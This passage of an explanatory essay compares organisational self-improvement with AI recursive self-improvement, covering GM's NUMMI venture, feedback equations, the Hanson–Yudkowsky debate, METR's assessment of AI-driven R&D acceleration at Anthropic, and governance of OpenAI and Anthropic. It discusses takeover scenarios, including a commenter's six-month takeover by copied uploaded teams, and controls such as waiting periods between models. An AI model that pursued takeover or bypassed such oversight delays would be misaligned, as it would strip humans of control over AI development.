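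In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives far more than it surprised the employees who worked on such models. The market had not helped, because executives needed forecasts about competitors and most of its questions were about Google's own plans. Schwarz blames himself for not finding out earlier what managers needed. He now runs a forecasting company, so he has a stake in the view that the method works and only the execution failed. Google still had a team running the market in August 2024.

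### General Motors and the NUMMI plant

General Motors (GM) had an unusually good opportunity to learn from a competitor. In 1982 it closed its factory in Fremont, California, where more than a fifth of the workforce could be absent on a given day. Two years later it reopened the factory as a joint venture with Toyota, called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM wanted to learn Toyota's methods, and Toyota wanted to find out whether they would work with American employees.

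Toyota ran the plant and hired mostly its former workers, including their union leaders. It sent several hundred of the workers it hired to Japan for training. Under GM, the assembly line had rarely stopped, and other workers repaired faulty cars afterwards. At NUMMI, anyone who saw a problem could pull a cord to call for help, and if the team did not fix it quickly, the line stopped. Teams then looked for the cause and changed how they did the job. GM had assumed that stopping the line was the most expensive thing a worker could do, while Toyota assumed that letting a fault through was worse. In Argyris and Schön's terms, adopting Toyota's system meant double-loop learning.

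According to *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), NUMMI took 19 hours to assemble a car in 1987, against 31 at GM's factory in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at a Toyota factory in Japan. It had about a third as many defects per car as Framingham, and the same number as the Japanese factory. Absenteeism fell to a few per cent. This was not a controlled experiment, and after two years of closure the workers had good reason to want the new plant to succeed. Still, Toyota got excellent results from much the same people, so the workers were not the main cause of the earlier poor results.

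GM sent managers to NUMMI to learn how it worked, but at first it then scattered them around the company, each among thousands of people who did things the old way. One manager told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 about an order to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The photographs couldn't show why workers felt safe pulling the cord to stop the line. When GM tried the system at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, many workers saw the teams as an attack on their seniority rights, and managers were reluctant to let anyone stop the line. Quality hardly improved, and GM closed the plant in 1992.

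Andrew Inkpen, who studied the venture for the *Strategic Management Journal* (2008), concluded that GM did learn from NUMMI once it had a systematic way of passing on what people had picked up there, although the story is often told as proof that it could not. Some of those people helped set up a successful new factory at Eisenach in Germany in the early 1990s, and GM later built a common production system for the whole company. By the mid-2000s its American factories were almost as productive as Toyota's, though GM still went bankrupt in 2009. The improvement took about twenty years, even though GM's staff could visit a working example in California whenever they liked.

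### Why redesign fails

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the routines that make an organisation reliable also make it hard to change. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did, which requires working in much the same way from one day to the next. Selection therefore favours organisations with a lot of inertia, by which Hannan and Freeman meant that an organisation reorganises more slowly than its surroundings change. They expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core: its stated mission, form of authority, basic technology and kind of customer.

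They also argued that changing the core is dangerous because it makes an old organisation resemble a new one, and new ones fail more often. Suppose an established firm has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year, and a new one has a 10 per cent chance that falls by one point a year. If the established firm leaves its core alone, it has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving the next seven years. If reorganising makes it as vulnerable as a new firm, the chance is about 60 per cent. If survival is all that matters, reorganising is worth it only when the firm's chance of closing would otherwise be more than about 7 per cent a year. Refusing to change can therefore be sensible even when the new design would be better once it was working.

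The evidence on whether major change endangers organisations is mixed. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) studied about a thousand Finnish newspapers and found that major changes raised the risk of closure at first, but that the risk then declined. But Heather Haveman (1992) found that change helped Californian savings banks after an upheaval in their industry, as long as the new business built on skills they already had.

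Redesigning an organisation is dangerous partly because it has to keep running in the meantime. A company can try a new method in one factory, as GM did, but it cannot make a complete copy of itself, redesign the copy and compare the two. A developer can do that with an AI system, which makes a bad redesign much easier to discover.

Managers who stand to lose from a change are another obstacle, particularly when it needs their approval. A GM supervisor whose authority came from giving orders had little to gain from teams that solved their own problems. Such managers can undermine a change without opposing it openly, by running a small trial, giving it too little time and reporting that it did not work.

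Even managers who want to copy a method may not be able to, because much of what makes it work is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea well known, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. In a factory, tacit knowledge includes judging which small faults will become big ones. People learn it from each other through practice, which would explain why consultants had to spend months in the Indian factories and why Toyota flew workers to Japan.

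Gabriel Szulanski (1996) compared these two obstacles in 122 attempts to transfer a good practice from one part of a company to another. Lack of motivation mattered less than he expected. The main problems were that the receiving unit could not absorb the knowledge, nobody knew exactly why the practice worked, and the two units got on badly. So replacing stubborn managers would probably solve less of the problem than many executives think.

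### The claim that 70 per cent of change programmes fail

Management writers often report that about 70 per cent of change programmes fail. Burnes and Jackson (2011) wrote in *Success and failure in organizational change* that there was "substantial evidence" for the figure. If they were right, it would be a convenient measure of how badly organisations modify themselves.

*Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (Hughes, 2011), published in the same year and journal, examined five well-known publications that gave the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. One was a 1993 book by Michael Hammer and James Champy on "re-engineering", the wholesale redesign of a company's processes. They wrote that 50 to 70 per cent of such efforts did not achieve the dramatic results their organisers intended, and called this an unscientific estimate. The estimate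 covered only re-engineering, and a programme can fall short of dramatic results without failing. In a 2000 *Harvard Business Review* article, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called the 70 per cent figure a "brutal fact" about all change programmes but gave no source, as StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* points out.

Hughes did not show that most programmes succeed, and the true failure rate may be higher than 70 per cent. In a later article, he complained that other researchers had cited his paper as if he had claimed that change fails.

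A single rate would mean little anyway, because it depends on who defines success and when. The Indian programme was a success measured by productivity after one year, but half a failure measured by how many of the practices were still in use after nine.

### Whether companies care about thinking better

Arbital claims that companies generally show little interest in fundamentally improving how they think. Its evidence is that very few have set up internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. It adds that crude attempts at self-improvement tend to bog a company down in bureaucracy.

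Embarrassment probably explains why senior managers closed or restricted four of the markets, but not what happened at Google, where the law and a lack of demand from managers did more damage. Prediction markets are also a narrow test, because a company that never tries one may still spend heavily on training, software and consultants. They are rare among the world's companies, though Cowgill and Zitzewitz list more than thirty other organisations that have tried one, including Microsoft, Boeing and NASA.

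The remark about bureaucracy is too sweeping. The Indian firms' new practices were largely bureaucratic (records, regular meetings and written procedures), and they made the firms more productive.

Some organisations have taken a sustained interest in how they think. Toyota is the clearest case, because it expects factory workers to study and improve their own methods as part of the job. Koch Industries ran a prediction market for almost five years, both to produce forecasts and to teach managers to think in probabilities. Of the 58 people it invited, 57 took part. IARPA paid for research on forecasting that any organisation could use. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic announced an internal prediction market for its decision-makers.

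Arbital's use of the word "fundamental" is easier to defend, since even Toyota improves its employees' procedures and skills but not their brains. But lack of interest is a poor explanation for most of the failures. GM was so eager to learn that it went into business with a competitor, and the Indian firms would have earned far more if they had known what to change. They had trouble recognising a better method, absorbing it and keeping it after the people who understood it had left. A company that shifts more of its thinking from people to software would have less of this trouble, because it can copy software exactly. AI developers have gone furthest in that direction and are already automating part of their own research.

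## Whether an organisation's improvements compound

A company that installs better planning software gets a one-time gain. If the software also helps the company's programmers write the next version faster, and that version helps them write a third faster still, the gains compound. By the end of the 2012 thread, both sides accepted that organisations improve themselves, but they still disagreed about how much one improvement helps with the next.

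### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation shows why some feedback is not enough for an intelligence explosion:

dI/dt = r × I^k

Here I is the organisation's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, and r sets the speed at the start. The exponent k is the strength of the feedback. When intelligence doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^k. If k is 0, a cleverer organisation gains no more each year than it did before. Suppose I starts at 1 and r is 0.1 a year:

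| k | I after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years | Years taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 10, 20, 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | no finite value | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |

When k is 1.5, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which becomes infinite in year 20. No real organisation can become infinitely intelligent, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, would have to slow the growth before then. But the dangerous case looks fairly ordinary until late. After ten years, the organisation is less than twice as intelligent as it would be if k were 0.5.

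When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, which can still be slow, although many people take the word to mean explosive. CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, whose balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. The rate r matters as well as the exponent k. If r were 2 a year instead of 0.1, a system with k equal to 1 would grow more than sevenfold in a year, and its rivals might never catch up.

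In Bostrom's terms, k is 1 if the system supplies all the effort itself and its recalcitrance stays constant. For k to be 1.5, the system would have to become easier to improve as it became more intelligent.

Nobody has measured k well for organisations. Researchers have no agreed unit of organisational intelligence, and the value of k depends on the unit. If one researcher measures I and another measures its square, a k of 0.5 for the first is a k of 0.75 for the second. Organisations also get many of their improvements from outside. A bank that becomes more efficient every year because computers get cheaper may look as though its own improvements are compounding. With the figures above, a researcher would also have to distinguish 2.3 from 2.7 using ten years of data, which would be hard even with a good measure.

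### Improving the process of improvement

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, wanted to strengthen this feedback. He divided an organisation's work into three kinds, which he called A, B and C. For a car maker, A is making cars, B is improving how it makes them, and C is improving how it does B. Engelbart thought that organisations neglected C. He also thought that competitors could share C work, since they all need better ways of improving.

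From the 1960s he ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute on this principle. His team built computer tools for writing, programming and working together, and then used those tools to build better ones. He called this bootstrapping. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, linked documents, video conferencing and two people editing the same text from different places.

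In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why this sort of effort has never led to a takeover. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. He pointed out that such loops are common in any economy and usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have changed the world economy's growth rate. He thought Engelbart had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan in real life. Engelbart understood a powerful new kind of tool before almost anyone else, knew that it could help to improve itself, and had a skilled team for years. Yet his laboratory lost its funding in the 1970s, several of its members moved to a Xerox research centre, and other companies made most of the money from its ideas.

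Hanson concluded that one group is unlikely to pull far ahead by improving its own tools, because any group depends on many things that other people make, and its own discoveries leak out.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change the human brain. A mouse and a good text editor save a programmer time, but the programmer still has to think of the next improvement with the same brain. He had illustrated the difference with a thought experiment in which human engineers double the speed of computer chips every two years. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the second doubling would take one year, because they would think twice as fast, and the third would take six months. An infinite series of doublings would be over in four years. In the equation, replacing the human engineers with programs raises k from 1 to 2.

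The thought experiment assumes that designing chips consists entirely of thinking. If half of the two years is spent building factories and running tests, faster engineers shorten only the other half, and every doubling still takes at least a year. Hanson makes a similar point about depending on other things.

Yudkowsky developed his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. His argument covers well-coordinated groups as well as single minds, since he uses the word "agency" to include both. But both explanations fit everything that happened before AI could do research, because nobody could see whether the brain was the main obstacle or one of many until an organisation could replace its members' brains with something better.

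### Git and other tools that help to build themselves

The best example of recursive improvement in the thread under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* is Git, which lets many programmers change the same software and combine their changes. Linus Torvalds began writing it in April 2005 and within days was using it to manage Git's own code, so the people who improve Git have benefited from every improvement since. A similar example was Eclipse, a program for writing software, which its developers use to write Eclipse itself. sbenthall added the example of the issue tracker, where a team lists faults in its software and plans for it. A better issue tracker changes what the team notices and works on next, so it arguably improves how the team thinks.

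The loop exists but is weak. If a programmer spends 5 per cent of the day on tasks that Git handles, a version of Git that cut that time to zero would make the programmer only about 5 per cent faster, and no further improvement to Git could help.

An opponent in the thread accepted that the dispute was about degree but doubted that a company could reach a multiplication factor of 1. In a nuclear reactor, this factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For an organisation, it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. At a factor of 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. The chain continues indefinitely only at 1 or above. A company below 1 could therefore benefit greatly from recursive improvement and still need a steady supply of ideas from elsewhere.

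People in the thread also argued about diminishing returns. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and AI, thought that humanity had long been getting less for each extra unit of effort. He cited a finding that scientific achievement, adjusted for population, has fallen since about the 1890s. Twentieth-century progress was still extraordinary. Growth can be rapid despite diminishing returns if people keep adding effort, as they did when the number of scientists rose, so rapid growth is not by itself evidence of strong feedback.

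Another commenter used computer science to argue that AI would hit limits too. Nobody can improve on the best possible method for solving a problem, and some problems are hard even with that method. If each extra stop on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the shortest route, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more stop in the same time. This counts against an unlimited explosion, but it gives little indication of where the limits are. A delivery company only needs a better route than its competitors have, which may not be the shortest possible one.

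### Growing quickly and leaving rivals behind

A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book pointed out, much as sbenthall had, that nothing in the standard argument for an intelligence explosion limits it to software. Anyone who expects such an explosion from AI but not from organisations needs to explain the difference, though the participant did not think such explanations were hard to find.

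Rob Bensinger's reply distinguished between ways an organisation might become unbeatable. It could gain a dominant advantage by inventing and monopolising a technology that gave it more wealth or destructive power than the rest of the world combined, without necessarily increasing its general intelligence. A new drug that made its staff cleverer, or a much better way of sharing information and filtering out bad ideas, would be closer to an intelligence explosion.

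Bensinger argued that all of these routes depend on a huge advantage for whoever gets there first. Competitors would copy a drug that worked unless the organisation could hide it, it took effect before they had time to copy it, or a taboo stopped them from using it. The other participant replied that growing quickly and keeping rivals from catching up are separate matters. Compounding also requires a series of improvements in which each helps to produce the next, so a single improvement, however large, does not qualify.

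Bensinger's conditions are hard for an ordinary company to meet. People who know its methods leave for competitors, and its customers can see what it sells. A government can keep a secret for longer, but even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

### Why the best companies do not take over by copying themselves

Living things became more capable over time without any of them redesigning itself, because the successful ones left more copies. If companies evolved this way, the economy might by now consist of descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago. Gwern asked in an essay on evolution why this hasn't happened. Companies vary and compete, and the bad ones close, but they have no reliable way to reproduce. A company consists of particular people and habits, so a new branch or spin-off starts with different people who know only part of what made the original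 good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025).

A hypothetical example shows how much fidelity matters. Suppose a company owes its success to 50 practices, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving whenever the company is copied. The first copy has only about an 8 per cent chance of getting all 50. After ten successive rounds of copying, about 60 per cent of the original practices remain on average. Selection can make up the loss only if the copies discover new practices at least as fast as they lose old ones.

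A company also has to copy its practices from departing staff to their replacements. The Indian textile plants in the consulting experiment dropped about half of their new practices in nine years, or roughly 7 per cent a year. A company that lost practices at that rate and added two useful ones every year would never have more than about 27, because at that point it would be losing two a year. To keep growing without outside help, it would need each existing practice to lead to more than about 0.07 new ones a year. Below that rate, the total would shrink even though existing practices still led to new ones.

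Some companies do copy themselves well. McDonald's has opened tens of thousands of similar restaurants, and Intel had a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which engineers reproduced the equipment and settings of a proven chip factory in each new one. Both companies had reduced the work of making a hamburger or a chip to instructions detailed enough to follow elsewhere. They could not do the same for the work of designing the menu or the next generation of chips, which is the work that would have to compound.

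Software removes this obstacle. Patel argues that a company of AIs could duplicate its best worker or a whole successful team, including whatever they had learned on the job but could not explain. A participant in the 2012 thread imagined uploading a competent team's minds, training one copy in each discipline and then duplicating the best. He thought such a team could take over the world in under six months without an intelligence explosion. An opponent replied that the copies would soon differ and would be hardly easier to coordinate than strangers. That is a fair objection to the takeover plan, but it matters less for research, where a thousand copies of a good programmer would be useful even if they disagreed about politics.

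### AI companies that use AI to build AI

AI developers are the best available test of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because they have begun to replace human thinking with AI in the work that produces better AI. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026 it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, a figure for August that was up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rise reflects better research or more lenient rating.

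Its other well-known figure is that a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it described as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

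None of these figures measures whether improvements compound. A company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster if its pace depended entirely on the other three quarters. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly but did not help with the rest, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the gain. In its August 2026 risk report, the company estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold and attributed most of the 2025 speed-up to causes other than AI. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

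### What METR found at Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests a stronger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of this feedback in any organisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

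METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

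The interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that METR chose the right method. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models might be less specialised for tests than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. With only the public ones, the acceleration is harder to see, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.)

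METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase the computing power used to train its models at a faster rate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also thought new staff, data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

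METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's own, since METR had criticised the company before. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence did not adequately support an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. It particularly distrusted a survey of Anthropic's staff, with good reason. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. The same caution applies to the claim Anthropic's staff now make that its best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive.

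Anthropic now says it has met the threshold in its policy, which previously seemed distant. After reviewing the August report, METR thought it plausible that the company had already met the threshold in July, although most of the researchers involved thought it more likely that it had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast, and the company has not published enough for anyone else to assess it.

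### From a doubling to an explosion

A doubling of the pace is large by the standards of ordinary organisations. GM, for example, took about twenty years to catch up with methods it could watch in use. But the doubling does not establish that k is above 1, because it could be a one-time increase. If a company hands its coding to AI and everything then goes twice as fast, r has doubled, but progress may continue at the new speed without accelerating again. If k is above 1, the speed should keep rising as the models improve. A year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish a one-time increase from continuing acceleration.

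A single advance appears to have sped up AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines and accelerating curves fit four measures of progress across the industry. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause appeared to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were one very good idea that human researchers could have had without any feedback from AI.

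In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, gives a reason to think that more is going on. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, the contribution from better methods must have tripled, from one unit to three.

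Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so tripling their labour alone would not triple the rate at which they find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case the rate rises with the square root of the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the researchers themselves would need to be sped up perhaps ten times. On this view, even steady progress at the new, faster rate is a sign of feedback.

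The reasoning is sound, but the number depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the ninefold increase would fall to less than fivefold. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the twelvefold figure Anthropic's staff report, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed poorly.

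She writes that if the acceleration does compound, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi draws a similar conclusion, and adds that one well-informed forecaster had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters who underestimated the first doubling may underestimate the next one too. However, the extrapolation assumes that nothing else starts to limit progress. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to appear within twelve months, whether in computing power, data or ideas, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final version.

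Improving AI also still depends on people. METR was told that most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called AI building its successor without people dangerous, and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic already has its own 14-day waiting period, with an exception for safety research.

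A delay of this kind has a large effect on compounding. Suppose the first new model takes ten months to build, and each model cuts the time needed for its successor by a fifth. The times are then 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, and however many models follow, they all arrive within 50 months. If the company must also wait two months after each model, only six arrive in that time, and it can never build more than six a year afterwards. The delay therefore prevents the runaway case, in which the intervals between models shrink towards zero. Progress could still be fast, because the delay does not limit how much better each model is than the last.

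Organisations that rely on people have always had delays like this, because training and reorganising take time. Nobody had to impose these delays, and an organisation cannot remove them while people do most of its thinking. An AI developer can remove more of them with each task it hands to its models, so Yudkowsky's explanation looks stronger than it did in 2008. Hanson's is not yet refuted, because Anthropic still buys its chips from other companies and its competitors have similar models within months.

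## Whether an organisation's goals survive its redesign

An organisation that improves itself for decades is dangerous in the way people fear AI could be only if it still has the same misaligned goal at the end. One commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* thought that organisations had never had an intelligence explosion because they lack a "goal focused self improvement method". The commenter argued that people know only crude ways to build a goal into an organisation's structure, so most of the goal has to stay in its members' heads, where it drifts as the members and their circumstances change.

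Goal drift makes some organisations less dangerous, because later members may lose interest in a bad goal. Aum Shinrikyo's successor groups, for example, did not carry on its attacks. But a union or charity that began with a good goal can also drift into pursuing a bad one without anybody choosing it.

### How goals drift

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how rules adopted as a means turn into ends. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules closely and promotes those who do. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when writing them. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American officials ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because he had not lived in the country continuously for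 five years. He had left to go to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* suggests why this happens more in organisations than in individuals. People rarely lose track of plans they made themselves. Someone driving to a supermarket to buy chocolate doesn't start opening the car door for its own sake. In a large organisation, opening the door may be the whole job of somebody who gets paid whether or not the driver reaches the supermarket.

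A reader of *Subsuming Purpose Part 1*, a LessWrong post on the same problem, objected that a manager who chose fundraising because it was the best way to serve the cause should notice when it no longer is. The manager probably would notice, but may be unable to act on it. Suppose the charity has gone from two fundraisers to thirty, while its research staff has stayed at ten. Fundraisers are now three quarters of the staff, some of them run departments, and their jobs depend on fundraising remaining the priority.

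Robert Michels found a related problem among the leaders of organisations. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, which were committed to democracy but had leaders who were hard to remove. A mass party needs full-time officials, who gain skills and contacts that ordinary members cannot match, and control of the party's newspapers and money. A former factory worker who becomes an official also has a salary and social position to lose if the government suppresses the party. He therefore becomes cautious, and starts to value the party's survival above the revolution it was meant to bring about.

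Michels called this tendency an "iron law of oligarchy", but it has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two rival parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Defeated leaders could go back to well-paid work as printers, so they had less to lose in an election than Michels's officials did.

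An organisation can also continue after achieving its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now called the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on the vaccine that the American government licensed in 1955, and annual cases of paralytic polio in the United States fell from about 21,000 in 1952 to fewer than 100 by 1965. The foundation still had a national network of volunteers who were very good at raising money. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis instead of closing, and it later concentrated on the health of mothers and babies. Few people would call this a bad outcome, but it suggests that an organisation with harmful methods may not stop once it has achieved its goal.

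### Charters, trusts and supermajority rules

Founders who expect drift often try to bind their successors. They can write the purpose into a charter, give the assets to trustees who may use them only for that purpose, or require a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, for any change.

Suppose a company's nine directors decide independently whether to drop its founding purpose, and each has an even chance of voting to drop it. They would drop it half the time if five votes were enough, about a quarter of the time if six were needed, and only 2 per cent of the time if eight were needed. A high threshold therefore protects well against accidental changes of mind. But if the company is about to run out of money, all nine directors face the same pressure, and the threshold may hardly matter.

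Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, left his paintings to a foundation near Philadelphia on condition that they stay exactly where he had hung them. By the early 2000s the foundation was in financial trouble, and other charities offered to help if it moved to the city centre. A judge allowed the move in 2004. The foundation reproduced Barnes's arrangement in the new building, so people still disagree about whether the judge saved his purpose or overrode it.

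A device that preserves an organisation's original goals can also preserve bad ones. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school enforced the racial restriction until 1968, when the courts ended it after years of litigation. The protections that make a charter hard to corrupt also make it hard to remove the founder's prejudices.

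### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its first announcement, it said it wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. To limit the influence of profit, they capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment had grown to $3 billion, the non-profit would have received $2 billion of it.

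In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to step down. The directors had not claimed to be protecting OpenAI's mission, so this was not a clean test of whether the structure could protect it. Still, it showed that legal control gives a board little power if staff and investors will not accept its decisions.

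In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a bigger change, under which the non-profit would keep a stake in the company but lose control of it. In an open letter, former employees, law professors and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan would remove the safeguards the founders had promised. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

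The change took effect in October 2025 and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

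OpenAI explained that building advanced AI would cost far more than it had expected, and that investors providing such large sums want ordinary shares. It added that the foundation's stake, then worth about $130 billion, would make it one of the richest charities in history. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, replied that the foundation's control was illusory, because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism had some force, since almost the same people sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business.

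OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. The filing for 2023 said the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without a need for financial return. The filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the new wording, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, had been in OpenAI's charter since 2018. OpenAI kept its stated goal but gave up a rule meant to stop profit from competing with it. Whether the goal itself has drifted depends on whether OpenAI puts it ahead of profit when the two conflict, which cannot be determined from the ownership structure.

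### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and added safeguards of their own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2024 that outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was because Anthropic had not published the required shareholder majorities.

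Anthropic made its best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, when it committed to pausing the development of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic said from the start that it might loosen the restrictions in an emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the trust, so the promise depended on the directors' continued support.

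In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It now promises to delay development only if its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant and Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety.

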